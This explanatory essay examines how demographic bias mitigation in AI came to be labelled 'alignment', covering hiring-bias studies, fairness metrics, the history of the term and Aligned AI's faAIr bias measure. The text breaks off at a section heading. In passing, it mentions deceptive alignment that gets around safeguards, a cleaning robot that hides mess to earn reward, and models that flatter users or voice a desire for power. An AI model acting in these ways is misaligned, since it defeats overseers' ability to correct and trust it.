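# When Bias Mitigation Is Presented as AI Alignment, and What the Label Changes

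## What do "bias mitigation" and "alignment" mean?

Bias mitigation means measuring and reducing differences in how an AI system treats or describes people of different demographic groups, such as women and men or Black and White job applicants. AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it. Researchers first used the term with very powerful systems in mind, but some companies and researchers now also apply it to bias mitigation. For example, the company Aligned AI sold tools against gender bias under the alignment label. Whether the term fits depends on what a speaker means by alignment and what they think follows from using one word for both.

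### Demographic bias

An AI system can allocate things such as loans or job interviews unequally, and it can also describe people in stereotyped ways. Hiring screens, which choose applicants to interview, are a common example of unequal allocation. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models act as a hiring manager. They created pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for every candidate in 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, was 2.12% of the total, somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap in an earlier field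 experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American firms. Of the other thirteen models, all released in 2024 or later, nine favoured the Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3 percentage points and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as unfair.

Leaving race and sex out of the data does not ensure that a model is free of bias. Lawyers and researchers call such traits protected attributes, meaning traits on which law or ethics restricts different treatment. Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, says its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that a federal judge nevertheless let a lawsuit against the company go forward in June 2026. One surviving claim is that the software can screen people out through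 "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations, and the ruling did not decide whether they are true. The statistical point behind the claim is well established. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that many features are each slightly correlated with a person's sex or race, and that a classifier can combine enough of them to infer the missing attribute quite accurately.

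The standard example in language is a model assuming that a nurse is a woman. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025 to rewrite short texts, some of which gave no clue to anyone's gender. The models tended to add "she" where the text mentioned a nurse and "he" where it mentioned a doctor. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse, and the model sometimes made the nurse a woman even after an opening that mentioned "the nurse and his partner".

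The unbiased answer is less obvious. In the United States, 87.3% of registered nurses were women in 2025, according to the labour statistics in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). Kotek and colleagues count any "he" or "she" that the original text did not support as an error. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares the genders a model assigns with the actual make-up of each occupation. If a model was given 100 nurses of unspecified gender and made 87 of them women and 13 men, it would do very well by the second standard and fail the first every time. So a claim to have reduced gender bias means little unless we know which standard was used.

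*Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) sorts the ways to reduce bias into better selection of training data, changes to the algorithm, and rules about when anyone should use AI at all, such as the moratoriums that some American jurisdictions placed on police use of facial recognition. A moratorium doesn't change the model, so bias mitigation includes more than model training.

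### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness for decisions such as hiring. The textbook chapter reduces them to essentially three. Let A be the applicant's group and Y the true outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would do the job well and Y = 0 if not. Let R be the score the system gives the applicant, and Ŷ the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for an interview. The expression P(X | Z) means the probability of X among people for whom Z holds.

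Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or independence, require the same share of each group to get an interview. For any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal error rates, also called equalised odds or separation, require the screen to be right and wrong equally often in each group. Good applicants must have the same chance of an interview whatever their group, and so must unsuitable ones:

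P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Equal meaning of a score, also called sufficiency, requires that applicants with the same score turn out well equally often in each group. For every score r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

A slightly stricter version, calibration by group, also requires the score to equal the true probability, so that 70% of the women and 70% of the men who score 0.7 would do the job well.

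A hiring screen can meet one of these criteria and fail the others, as an invented case shows. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 in each group would do the job well. The screen picks 30 men, of whom 28 are suitable, and 30 women, of whom 16 are. Selection rates are equal at 30%, but error rates differ because the screen misses 12 of the 40 suitable men and 24 of the 40 suitable women. Of those picked, 93% of the men are suitable but only 53% of the women. The textbook warns of this pattern, in which an employer chooses carefully from one group and carelessly from another, and the second group then acquires a poor record.

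The same source also discusses problems with the other measures. If one group contains a larger share of suitable applicants, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, and forcing them to be equal makes the predictor worse for someone. The outcome Y may also reflect past discrimination, for instance where "did the job well" really means "got good ratings from a prejudiced manager". Scores often come to mean the same thing for each group through ordinary training, with no attempt at fairness, so a company that points to this has not shown much effort. Xiang notes that some of the measures conflict with each other.

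None of this applies neatly to the nurse, because an imaginary nurse in a story has no true outcome for a prediction to match. Researchers instead count pronouns or, as Gadhia and colleagues do, compare a model's stories about women with its stories about men for how positive and how varied they are.

### Spurious cues and underspecification

The nurse example also shows how a model acquires a bias by relying on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the situations where people use the model. In ordinary text, the word "nurse" usually predicts the pronoun "she", but that prediction is wrong when the nurse is a man.

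Underspecification occurs when several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new cases. A developer then cannot tell from good performance on familiar examples which rule the model has learned. Test sentences from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the problem. A text mentions a technician, refers to him as "he", and then leaves a gap for the technician's next pronoun. A model could reuse the technician's own pronoun, repeat the last pronoun in the text, or follow the stereotype for technicians, and all three rules give "he". If the technician is instead "they", and a sentence about a customer who is "she" comes before the gap, the rules give "they", "she" and "he" respectively, and only "they" is right. Trinley and colleagues found that the models whose internals they examined used all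 three rules, and that a mixture of the three accounted for 91 to 99.5% of the models' choices.

### Narrow and broad alignment

The worry behind alignment is much older than language models. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. The work also repeats a common modern definition, under which an artificial agent is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants.

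In the narrow sense, alignment means ensuring that highly capable AI systems pursue intended goals, including where people cannot check their work. The last condition makes this hard. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise a system that knows more or can do more than its supervisor. One proposal is debate, in which the system defends its answer against challenges from another AI, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have judged the answer directly decides who won. To test such a method, researchers can choose a task on which the model beats the supervisor but an expert beats the model, and have the expert check the result.

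In 2023 an essay in The Conversation attacked alignment in roughly this sense. It objected that the field focused on hypothetical future systems while existing ones did harm, and argued that attention should shift from alignment to concrete safety problems such as bias.

In the broad sense, alignment is any training or editing that makes a model behave as its developers or users want. This sense became common with preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or another model, rate as better. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Justice After Identity* (2026) recounts the main steps in the method's development. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed that developers could use human preferences to train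 a system to do difficult tasks, even when the desired behaviour was hard to specify in advance. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations and ranked answers to make language models much more helpful.

This procedure leaves open what the raters reward. They can prefer the more accurate answer, the politer one, the one that refuses to help with a crime, or the one that does not assume the nurse is a woman. Because people called the procedure alignment, the word could spread to whatever developers used the procedure for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates preference alignment (matters of taste such as writing style) from value alignment (fairness, helpfulness, honesty) and safety alignment (resisting malicious requests). Few writers draw such careful distinctions. Gao and colleagues use the term broadly when they suggest that changes in "post-training alignment" reversed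 the racial gap in hiring decisions. They compared finished models by release date, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 language-processing papers from 2022 to 2025 on alignment with social expectations, grouped by topic from their abstracts. The largest of the ten groups, with 45 papers, treated alignment as measuring and reducing demographic and political bias. Because the review deliberately looked for papers with a social focus, that share is weak evidence about alignment research as a whole, but it does show that this broad sense of "alignment" is well established in language processing. Dönmez and Falenska complain that the term is often used as a catch-all.

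Distinguishing these two senses resolves part of the dispute. If developers want a chatbot to stop assuming that nurses are women, and train it to stop, they are by definition doing alignment in the broad sense. They may not have made any progress on alignment in the narrow sense, so a company that switches from the broad sense to the narrow one without saying so claims more than it has shown.

### Two claims behind one label

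People who describe bias mitigation as alignment may be making either of two claims. The shared-method claim is that the same techniques solve both demographic bias and misaligned goals. The shared-category claim is that bias work and alignment work should share a name, and that funders and governments should handle them together.

Representation editing illustrates the shared-method claim. It changes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while handling a text) or its weights (the numbers fixed in training) to remove or weaken a chosen concept. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), for example, treats gender as a single direction among a model's activations, and researchers can push the model either way along it. The same kind of tool can also strengthen a concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers strengthened a feature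 of Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Before the edit, the model gave a mixture of "she" and "he". Afterwards it gave only "she" and "her" and added a remark about stereotypes, so the edit made the pronouns less balanced despite the feature's label. The researchers also used the tool on a feature for hatred, and the model produced racist abuse. The tool evidently works on more than one concept, but supporting the shared-method claim would take an experiment on a system pursuing a wrong goal, and neither of these involved one.

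Even if one editing technique could remove both the influence of names from a hiring screen and a hidden aim from a programming agent, the shared-category claim could still be false. A government might sensibly leave the hiring screen with the agency that enforces employment law and hears applicants' complaints, and send the programming agent to specialists in dangerous behaviour. Hospitals and pipeline inspectors both use X-rays to find cracks, but that doesn't mean one institution should do both jobs.

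Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which covers both biased decisions and catastrophes. They want researchers on the two problems to work more closely together and to share a place in political debate. Their argument is based on harm, so it would hold even if no technique for one problem helped with the other. But it supports a common field called AI safety, and a reader could accept it and still object to calling bias mitigation "alignment."

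Changing a project's label does not by itself support the shared-method claim or the shared-category claim. Suppose a team counts how often a model writes "she" for a nurse, retrains the model on more balanced text and counts again. The team calls this bias mitigation one year and alignment the next. If the data, method, test and intended use stay the same, only the label has changed, however good the project may be. The shared-method claim would gain support if the team's technique also corrected a wrongly learned goal that had nothing to do with demographic groups. The shared-category claim would need evidence from outside the laboratory, such as a funder or regulator handling the two problems better together than apart.

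## How did work on demographic bias come to be called alignment?

The broad sense of "alignment", which includes work on demographic bias such as the pronouns a model uses for nurses, is fairly new. In 2016 a widely cited research agenda on AI safety listed discrimination as a related but separate problem. By 2022 OpenAI's description of an aligned model included freedom from bias. Documents from those years show who broadened the term and the reasons they gave.

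### Separate beginnings

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of very advanced AI, say that the term "AI alignment problem" first appeared in "Corrigibility", a 2014 paper by Soares and others. A corrigible system accepts correction from the people responsible for it. The early use of "alignment" was therefore about controlling highly capable machines, not about hiring or lending.

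Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought some of these worries into ordinary machine-learning research. The paper dealt with accidents, cases where a designer had one objective in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

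Amodei and colleagues did not include fairness in their list of accident problems. In the introduction they strongly supported work on it, along with privacy, security and other topics, but said they would discuss a different class of problem. Near the end they listed fairness as one of six related problems, which they described as the question of how to make sure systems don't discriminate. They expected research on these problems to overlap with research on accidents.

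Amodei and colleagues defined accidents broadly enough to include a good deal of demographic bias. One source of accidents on their list was poorly curated training data. Suppose a company wants to find the best applicants, trains a hiring screen on old records in which managers favoured men, and finds that the screen favours men too. The designer had the right objective, and the system did harm that nobody intended. Amodei and colleagues could have called this an accident, but they left such cases to the people already studying fairness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the original problems with systems in real use, in order to find aspects of the harm that the 2016 categories did not cover.

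The people studying fairness had their own concerns. In the summer of 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, was biased against Black people. Fairness researchers soon had their own conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, which first met in 2018 and later became known as FAccT. Safety researchers were gaining ground at about the same time. According to the writer Brian Christian, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, anyone who mentioned working on safety in 2016 got a perplexed reaction. A year later there was a full-day workshop on the subject.

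### Brian Christian's book

Brian Christian saw people concerned with long-term AI risks and people concerned with the ethics of current systems converging. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview, he said he began working full-time on a book in 2016. By then, Nick Bostrom had warned about long-term risks in *Superintelligence*, and Cathy O'Neil had warned about the ethics of current systems in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Christian had a hunch that both concerns belonged to one project, making machine-learning systems do what people want. On this view, a parole model with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion raise the same basic problem.

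Christian also recalled that this view was "pretty polarising", with about half the people he talked to agreeing. Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 agenda, was one who agreed. By Christian's account, he thought people underappreciated how closely related the problems were "even at a technical level". This version of the shared-method claim goes further than the agenda's remark about likely overlap. But Christian was recalling a conversation from years earlier, and he did not choose his interviewees as a sample of either field.

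The book came out in October 2020 as *The Alignment Problem*. According to Kirkus Reviews, it begins with errors made by two programs. Researchers asked one to complete analogies, and when they started with "doctor" and replaced "man" with "woman", it returned "nurse". The other labelled a photograph of two African Americans "gorillas". A reader who learned the word "alignment" from this book encountered sexist and racist errors first, and agents that pursue the wrong goal only later.

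The website for Christian's *The Alignment Problem* describes systems that do not do what people want, with "ethical and potentially existential risks", and adds, "Researchers call this the alignment problem." Its next examples are gender bias in résumé screening and racial differences in bail and parole decisions. This description overstated the agreement among researchers, since half of Christian's own contacts had rejected the idea that the two fields shared a project. But the book reached people in both fields. Its website carries praise from O'Neil, who commended its survey of the fairness community, and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

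Christian told his interviewer that data scientists at ordinary companies had also read the book. Even a firm selling eyeglasses online, he said, now had to think about bias, representation and what its system was optimising. Such a firm faced these practical problems whatever it thought about superintelligence, and the book gave them the name "alignment".

### "Helpful, honest, and harmless"

A year later Anthropic, then a new AI company whose researchers included Amodei, gave "alignment" a definition that explicitly covered discrimination. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Under "harmless", Askell and colleagues first rule out offensive and discriminatory behaviour, including the kind conveyed by "subtext or bias", and then require the AI to refuse to help with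 dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

Askell and colleagues said they wanted such a broad definition because a language assistant can receive almost any request, so it can fail in many ways, and a broad definition encourages testers to look for all of them. Some critics thought alignment was speculative, or a distraction from the harm that existing systems do. Askell and colleagues replied that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless would itself reduce that harm. They shared the concern of researchers who expected extremely capable systems to pose a different kind of problem, but argued that aligning current models was the best place to begin.

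An appendix connects the three words to a more general idea of alignment, which is roughly the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. If an assistant always acts in the interests of a group of people, including their interest in not being harmed or misled, it probably ranks outcomes much as they do. By this definition, an assistant that discriminates is misaligned with the people it harms.

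This depends heavily on whose ranking counts. If an employer asks an assistant to reject every applicant over fifty and it refuses, it is less aligned with the employer and more aligned with the older applicants. Askell and colleagues recognised the general difficulty, noting that an assistant that refuses to help someone build a bomb is to that extent unaligned with that person. They left open whether an AI should be aligned with its users, its developers or humanity, but held that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

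The same appendix mentions a fourth word the group considered, "handleable". A handleable assistant would respond to people's feedback and carry out their instructions as they meant them, which is close to what Soares and his co-authors had called corrigibility. Askell and colleagues thought it a good candidate but kept the list at three, reasoning that an assistant that is not handleable is also less helpful and more harmful. So the best-known short definition of an aligned assistant includes avoiding harm, which they explained partly as avoiding discrimination, but does not separately list the property the term was coined for. They added that they had not chosen the criteria with the security of AI systems in mind, and that preventing serious harm from systems that were not fully aligned might take further work.

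### InstructGPT

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3, would be the default language models on the company's API. OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Part of its stated motivation was to reduce "the harms and biases of language models", but it warned that the new models still produced biased text.

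The technical paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), followed in March. It defined alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as following an instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and "not being biased, toxic, or otherwise harmful." So someone who asks for a story about a nurse also implicitly intends that the story not be biased. Most users may well want that, but the definition relies on an assumption about them that fails when a user asks for a sexist joke.

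OpenAI used the preference training described earlier, with about 40 contractors supplying the example answers and the rankings. No separate step dealt with demographic bias. Ouyang and colleagues tested for it afterwards with modified versions of two public datasets, Winogender, which concerns gender, and CrowS-Pairs, which covers social biases more widely. Each consists of pairs of sentences. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences in a pair. If the model gives one sentence a relative probability p and the other 1 − p, the entropy of its choice, in bits, is

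H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model with no preference has p = 0.5 and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model that favours the version with a female nurse by nine to one scores about 0.47 bits, as does one that favours the male nurse by the same ratio. The measure therefore detects a strong preference but not whether that preference follows a stereotype.

By this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. When the researchers instructed the main version of the model to be respectful, its entropy fell, which counts as more bias. Ouyang and colleagues found the pattern unclear because the model seemed to become more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotyped. But contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and the InstructGPT models produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful.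 The project counted as alignment because of its aim and the overall improvement, even though bias, which it had included under alignment, did not improve.

On the day OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Kahn (2022) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that GPT-3's text could be sexist, racist and Islamophobic. He listed this with its failure to follow instructions and its tendency to make things up, and then reported that OpenAI had made progress on "these alignment problems". He also included a warning from Jan Leike, an OpenAI alignment researcher, that the new model would still sometimes say something toxic. But a reader could reasonably have concluded that InstructGPT was less sexist, which the bias tests did not show.

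Ouyang and colleagues were more careful about the narrow sense of alignment. They acknowledged that by working on current models they were "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argued that the work still showed which techniques succeed in practice, and that preference training was a component of several proposals for aligning such systems. They also stressed that they had aligned the model to particular people: the contractors, OpenAI's own researchers and, indirectly, its customers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The researchers suggested that when a text especially affects a minority group, it might be right to give that group's preferences more weight. Fairness was therefore a property they tested for and also a consideration in deciding whose preferences should train the model.

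### How the name spread

With InstructGPT, the alignment label applied to a product, a set of tests and a team. OpenAI described the model it supplied to customers as "more aligned", and that description covered safety, truthfulness and bias. Other developers put the word into names, such as Aligned AI and the GenderAlign dataset, which is for reducing gender bias in language models.

Once researchers had reported bias tests as part of alignment work, others could do the same. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept Anthropic's three-word definition and again examined gender bias. The researchers found that the biases of their trained models correlated very strongly with those of the models they had started from. They worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful biases that would show up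 in subtler situations. They treated remaining bias as a sign of incomplete alignment and evidently saw no need to argue for the connection.

The label also depended on which team did the work. InstructGPT was a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, which Leike helped lead. When such a team tests a model for gender bias, the test becomes part of alignment research without anyone renaming a fairness group or merging it with another. A different team could have run the same test on the same model and called it a fairness evaluation.

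### Bias under the heading of safety

By 2025 the large chatbot companies were discussing bias as part of a much wider subject that they usually called safety. De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined this practice in *What is Safety?*, a study for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust", "responsibility" and "safety", and collected 25 documents from each company, mostly blog posts and opinion pieces, finishing in July 2025. They then used critical discourse analysis, coding the documents by topic and by how the companies presented themselves.

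The companies described a wide range of risks. Google's documents included the amplification of bias and misinformation, but also deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its aims conflict with its instructions and gets around the safeguards. Anthropic's mentioned models that flatter users or state a desire for power, and the possible use of AI to make biological weapons. In one Google document a cleaning robot hides dirt under the carpet, much like the robot that covers up messes in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. That paper had set bias aside, but the companies' writing also dealt with it.

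De and colleagues, who were mainly interested in power, found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with governments, users and civil society, but rarely made clear who would answer for harm that had already happened. The companies invited outsiders to collaborate but also asked for limited regulation. Anthropic, for instance, wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Unclear accountability may be a practical problem in cases of bias, because a rejected applicant needs to know who is accountable for the decision and cannot learn that from a general promise to keep improving safety.

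The study is limited as evidence about the word "alignment". De and colleagues chose documents for their connection with safety and related ideas, so they did not measure how often companies call bias work alignment. They left out marketing material and collected the documents as a single set, which cannot show whether usage was changing. They also point out that their method relies on interpretation and that three companies do not represent the industry. They document a habit of treating bias and catastrophe as parts of one subject, which is closer to the shared-category claim than to any claim about technique.

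### Alignment at the fairness conference

Work on alignment has also drawn on familiar examples from fairness research. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, presented at FAccT in June 2026, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) used predictive policing as an example of misalignment. Police departments use predictive systems to decide where to send officers, with the stated goal of reducing crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the systems on past arrests. Arrest records reflect where police have been as well as where crimes happened. The system sends more officers to heavily policed neighbourhoods, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

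LaCroix analyses this with the principal-agent framework from economics, which describes the problems that can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). In his account, misalignment can come from a badly chosen objective, such as predicting arrests instead of crime, from people's inability to see or check what a system is doing, or from conflict among the people whose interests are at stake. He divides these people into shareholders, such as developers, companies and users, and stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects. Residents of an over-policed neighbourhood are stakeholders with little power to correct the system.

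LaCroix uses the word differently from OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues asked whether the model followed users' intentions, while LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. A policing system could satisfy its developer and the police department and still be misaligned with the residents. He thinks better engineering alone can't settle such a conflict and that institutions have to manage it. He has adopted the alignment researchers' term to argue that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, a conclusion many fairness researchers could have reached without the term.

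### Deliberate relabelling or gradual drift?

OpenAI and Anthropic began projects under the name of alignment and made bias part of what those projects covered, rather than renaming existing bias projects. The documents from 2016 to 2022 contain no case of deliberate relabelling, which would mean keeping a project the same and changing its name to gain something, such as money or attention. Evidence of relabelling would be the same work appearing under both names, preferably with a record of why the name changed.

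A few people deliberately and openly broadened the meaning of "alignment". Christian treated safety and fairness as one project in his book, although he knew that many researchers rejected that view. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that people use "aligned" to mean different things before giving their own definition and arguing for it.

The later evidence looks more like unplanned drift in the word's meaning. Kahn called sexist output an alignment problem in a news report without defending the phrase. By 2026, Gao and colleagues, studying racial gaps in hiring decisions, had attributed a change to "post-training alignment" in passing, and in the review by Dönmez and Falenska, the largest group of papers on social alignment dealt with bias. Writers like these did not need to redefine "alignment" because the broad sense was already in use.

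Published documents are a poor guide to private motives, and both companies stood to gain from a definition that counted improvements to a commercial assistant as progress on alignment. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues distinguished InstructGPT from other companies' fine-tuned models by its aim rather than its technique. They said that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before using them, but do so to suit their own needs, whereas InstructGPT was meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. An outsider with access to a company's data and test results can check them, but has little way to check the company's aim, so any company that fine-tunes a model on human feedback can call the result alignment.

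## What did Aligned AI sell, and how did it connect gender bias to alignment?

Aligned AI, a small company in Oxford, started with alignment in the narrow sense and later offered tools against gender bias and toxic language. Its founders, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, expected the same research to help with both the faults of current chatbots and the dangers of far more capable systems. The evidence for this is weaker for gender bias than for toxic language.

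### From existential risk to "alignment as a service"

The *Aligned AI* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes the company as a benefit corporation that launched in February 2022 to reduce existential risk from AI. A benefit corporation commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. Existential risk is the risk that something wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

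Armstrong came from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and his earlier research included corrigibility. Gorman met him in San Francisco when he gave a talk arguing that an AI will misjudge what people want if it relies only on their behaviour (Lev-Ram, 2023, *Meet Rebecca Gorman*).

The founders thought AI safety was stuck on one problem, which they called value extrapolation: how to extend values from one context to another. They considered solving it necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. In Armstrong's *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in March 2022, the company gave an example. Suppose people show a superintelligent system videos of happy people to teach it what they value. It might conclude that it should make people happy or that it should make more videos of happy people, and the videos fit the second conclusion better.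 The company wanted a system that would notice both possibilities and pursue both goals, which would be safer than pursuing only the videos. This is underspecification, as with the pronouns in the test sentences about the technician, but a misreading here could do much more harm.

In the post announcing Aligned AI, its founders said alignment had to be in use throughout the world's algorithms before anyone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. So they planned to start by offering "alignment as a service" for more limited systems. They expected companies to value algorithms that did not misbehave in new situations and that asked for guidance when something was ambiguous.

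During the question session, someone asked why the founders had not set up a charity. Gorman said she used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in. She would ask about everybody else, and Aligned AI was their answer. She also thought a business could attract talented people who wanted a good income, including those who planned to give much of it away.

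The same questioner asked why anyone would buy the product if governments did not require it. Gorman compared it to the computer-aided design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers. Engineers would want that software even without regulations, because they need their bridges to stay up. Companies similarly want to avoid paying for public relations and legal settlements when an AI system goes wrong.

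This argument works better for demographic bias than for existential risk. The owner of a discriminatory hiring screen can be sued this year, as the case against Workday shows, but a firm pays nothing for making human extinction slightly more likely. So the founders had a commercial reason to work on bias whether or not that work helped with the problem they had set out to solve.

### What readers advised

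One reader of the founding post predicted a better market for a package of "trustworthy AI services" that covered bias and privacy along with alignment. Companies already wanted help with bias, so Aligned AI would mostly have to persuade them that it was the best provider, with less need to explain an unfamiliar service. Customers would also have to share their algorithms with fewer outsiders. The reader hoped that competition might then push existing AI ethics consultancies to offer alignment services too. Another comment suggested partnering with one of those consultancies so that Aligned AI could concentrate on alignment. The company welcomed the advice.

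Another reader liked what they could guess of the research plan and was inclined to trust the founders' judgement, but was "slightly worried" that immediate deployment would distract them from problems specific to AGI. Others wanted more detail, and one asked whether the company could align a language model with 20 billion parameters and roughly what that would cost. The public reply was to contact Gorman on LinkedIn.

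Someone also asked how the founders would know when they had solved value extrapolation. The company listed several kinds of evidence: success in situations that people can test completely, success on testable parts of harder situations, strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, and failed attempts to break the method. Tests on current chatbots can supply some of this evidence but reveal little about extreme situations.

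It is unclear whether the advice about bundling influenced the company. By the end of 2023, Aligned AI offered something close to the package the reader had described, with a measure of gender bias called faAIr, a tool for reducing that bias called EquitAI, and a filter for toxic language.

### How faAIr measures gender bias

In *Measuring and removing bias in AI*, a set of slides for the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, Gorman and Armstrong define bias as a difference between a model's outputs for women and for men that isn't legitimate. A model is biased if it completes "Women don't belong in" with "the workplace" but would not write the same about men. Suggesting Sue as a name for a girl and James for a boy is a legitimate difference.

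To apply faAIr, a tester takes a prompt that refers to a woman and writes a second version that differs only in referring to a man. The tester gives both to the model and compares the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The further apart the probabilities are, the more the model's output depends on gender. The tester repeats this for many prompts and averages the results into one score.

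The slides use this example: "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late. Who was late?" The sentence doesn't settle the matter, and neither does the version with "he". The model's answers were:

| Pronoun in the prompt | "The nurse" | "The doctor" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| he | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Gorman and Armstrong summarise the bias as 90–10 against 10–90, which is loosely rounded. Excluding the other answers, the split would be 89–11 for "she" and 5–95 for "he". With either set of figures, changing one pronoun almost reverses the answer.

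SiliconANGLE's *A new study finds ChatGPT is quite gender-biased* (2023) reports that the score measures how much information gender gives about the model's next tokens. Neither that report nor the slides contain the exact formula, which is more likely to be in the company's article "Using faAIr to measure gender bias in LLMs".

A published measure that follows the same idea is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which appears in the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). Let P_f be the model's probabilities for the female prompt, P_m those for the male prompt, and P_a the average of the two. Then

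D_JS(P_f ‖ P_m) = ½ D_KL(P_f ‖ P_a) + ½ D_KL(P_m ‖ P_a)

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible answer x, it takes the probability under P, multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and adds up the results:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 bits if gender makes no difference and 1 bit if the two prompts never lead to the same answer. For 90–10 against 10–90, the average is 50–50 and the divergence is about 0.53 bits. The unrounded figures in the table give about 0.58. If you chose "she" or "he" by tossing a coin and showed a friend only the model's answer, it would on average give the friend a little over half of the information needed to identify the pronoun in the prompt. This measure fits the question the faAIr researchers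 asked, though they may have used a different formula.

On any measure of this kind, a model that blamed the nurse 90% of the time for both pronouns would score zero, however unfair it was to nurses. An entropy test like the one for InstructGPT would penalise the same model for being so confident in its answer. Neither kind of measure can distinguish a model that follows the stereotype from one that reverses it.

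The example also raises the earlier question of which standard to use. Most American nurses are women, so a reader who knew nothing else could reasonably treat "she" as a clue that the nurse was late. By faAIr's standard that is bias, because the answer changes with gender. Whether it should count as bias depends on which differences are legitimate, and the slides don't explain how faAIr distinguishes them. A model that mentions pregnancy more often after "she" than after "he" would also show a contrast. Someone has to judge which contrasts are acceptable, because a formula can't settle that.

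### The ranking of 13 models

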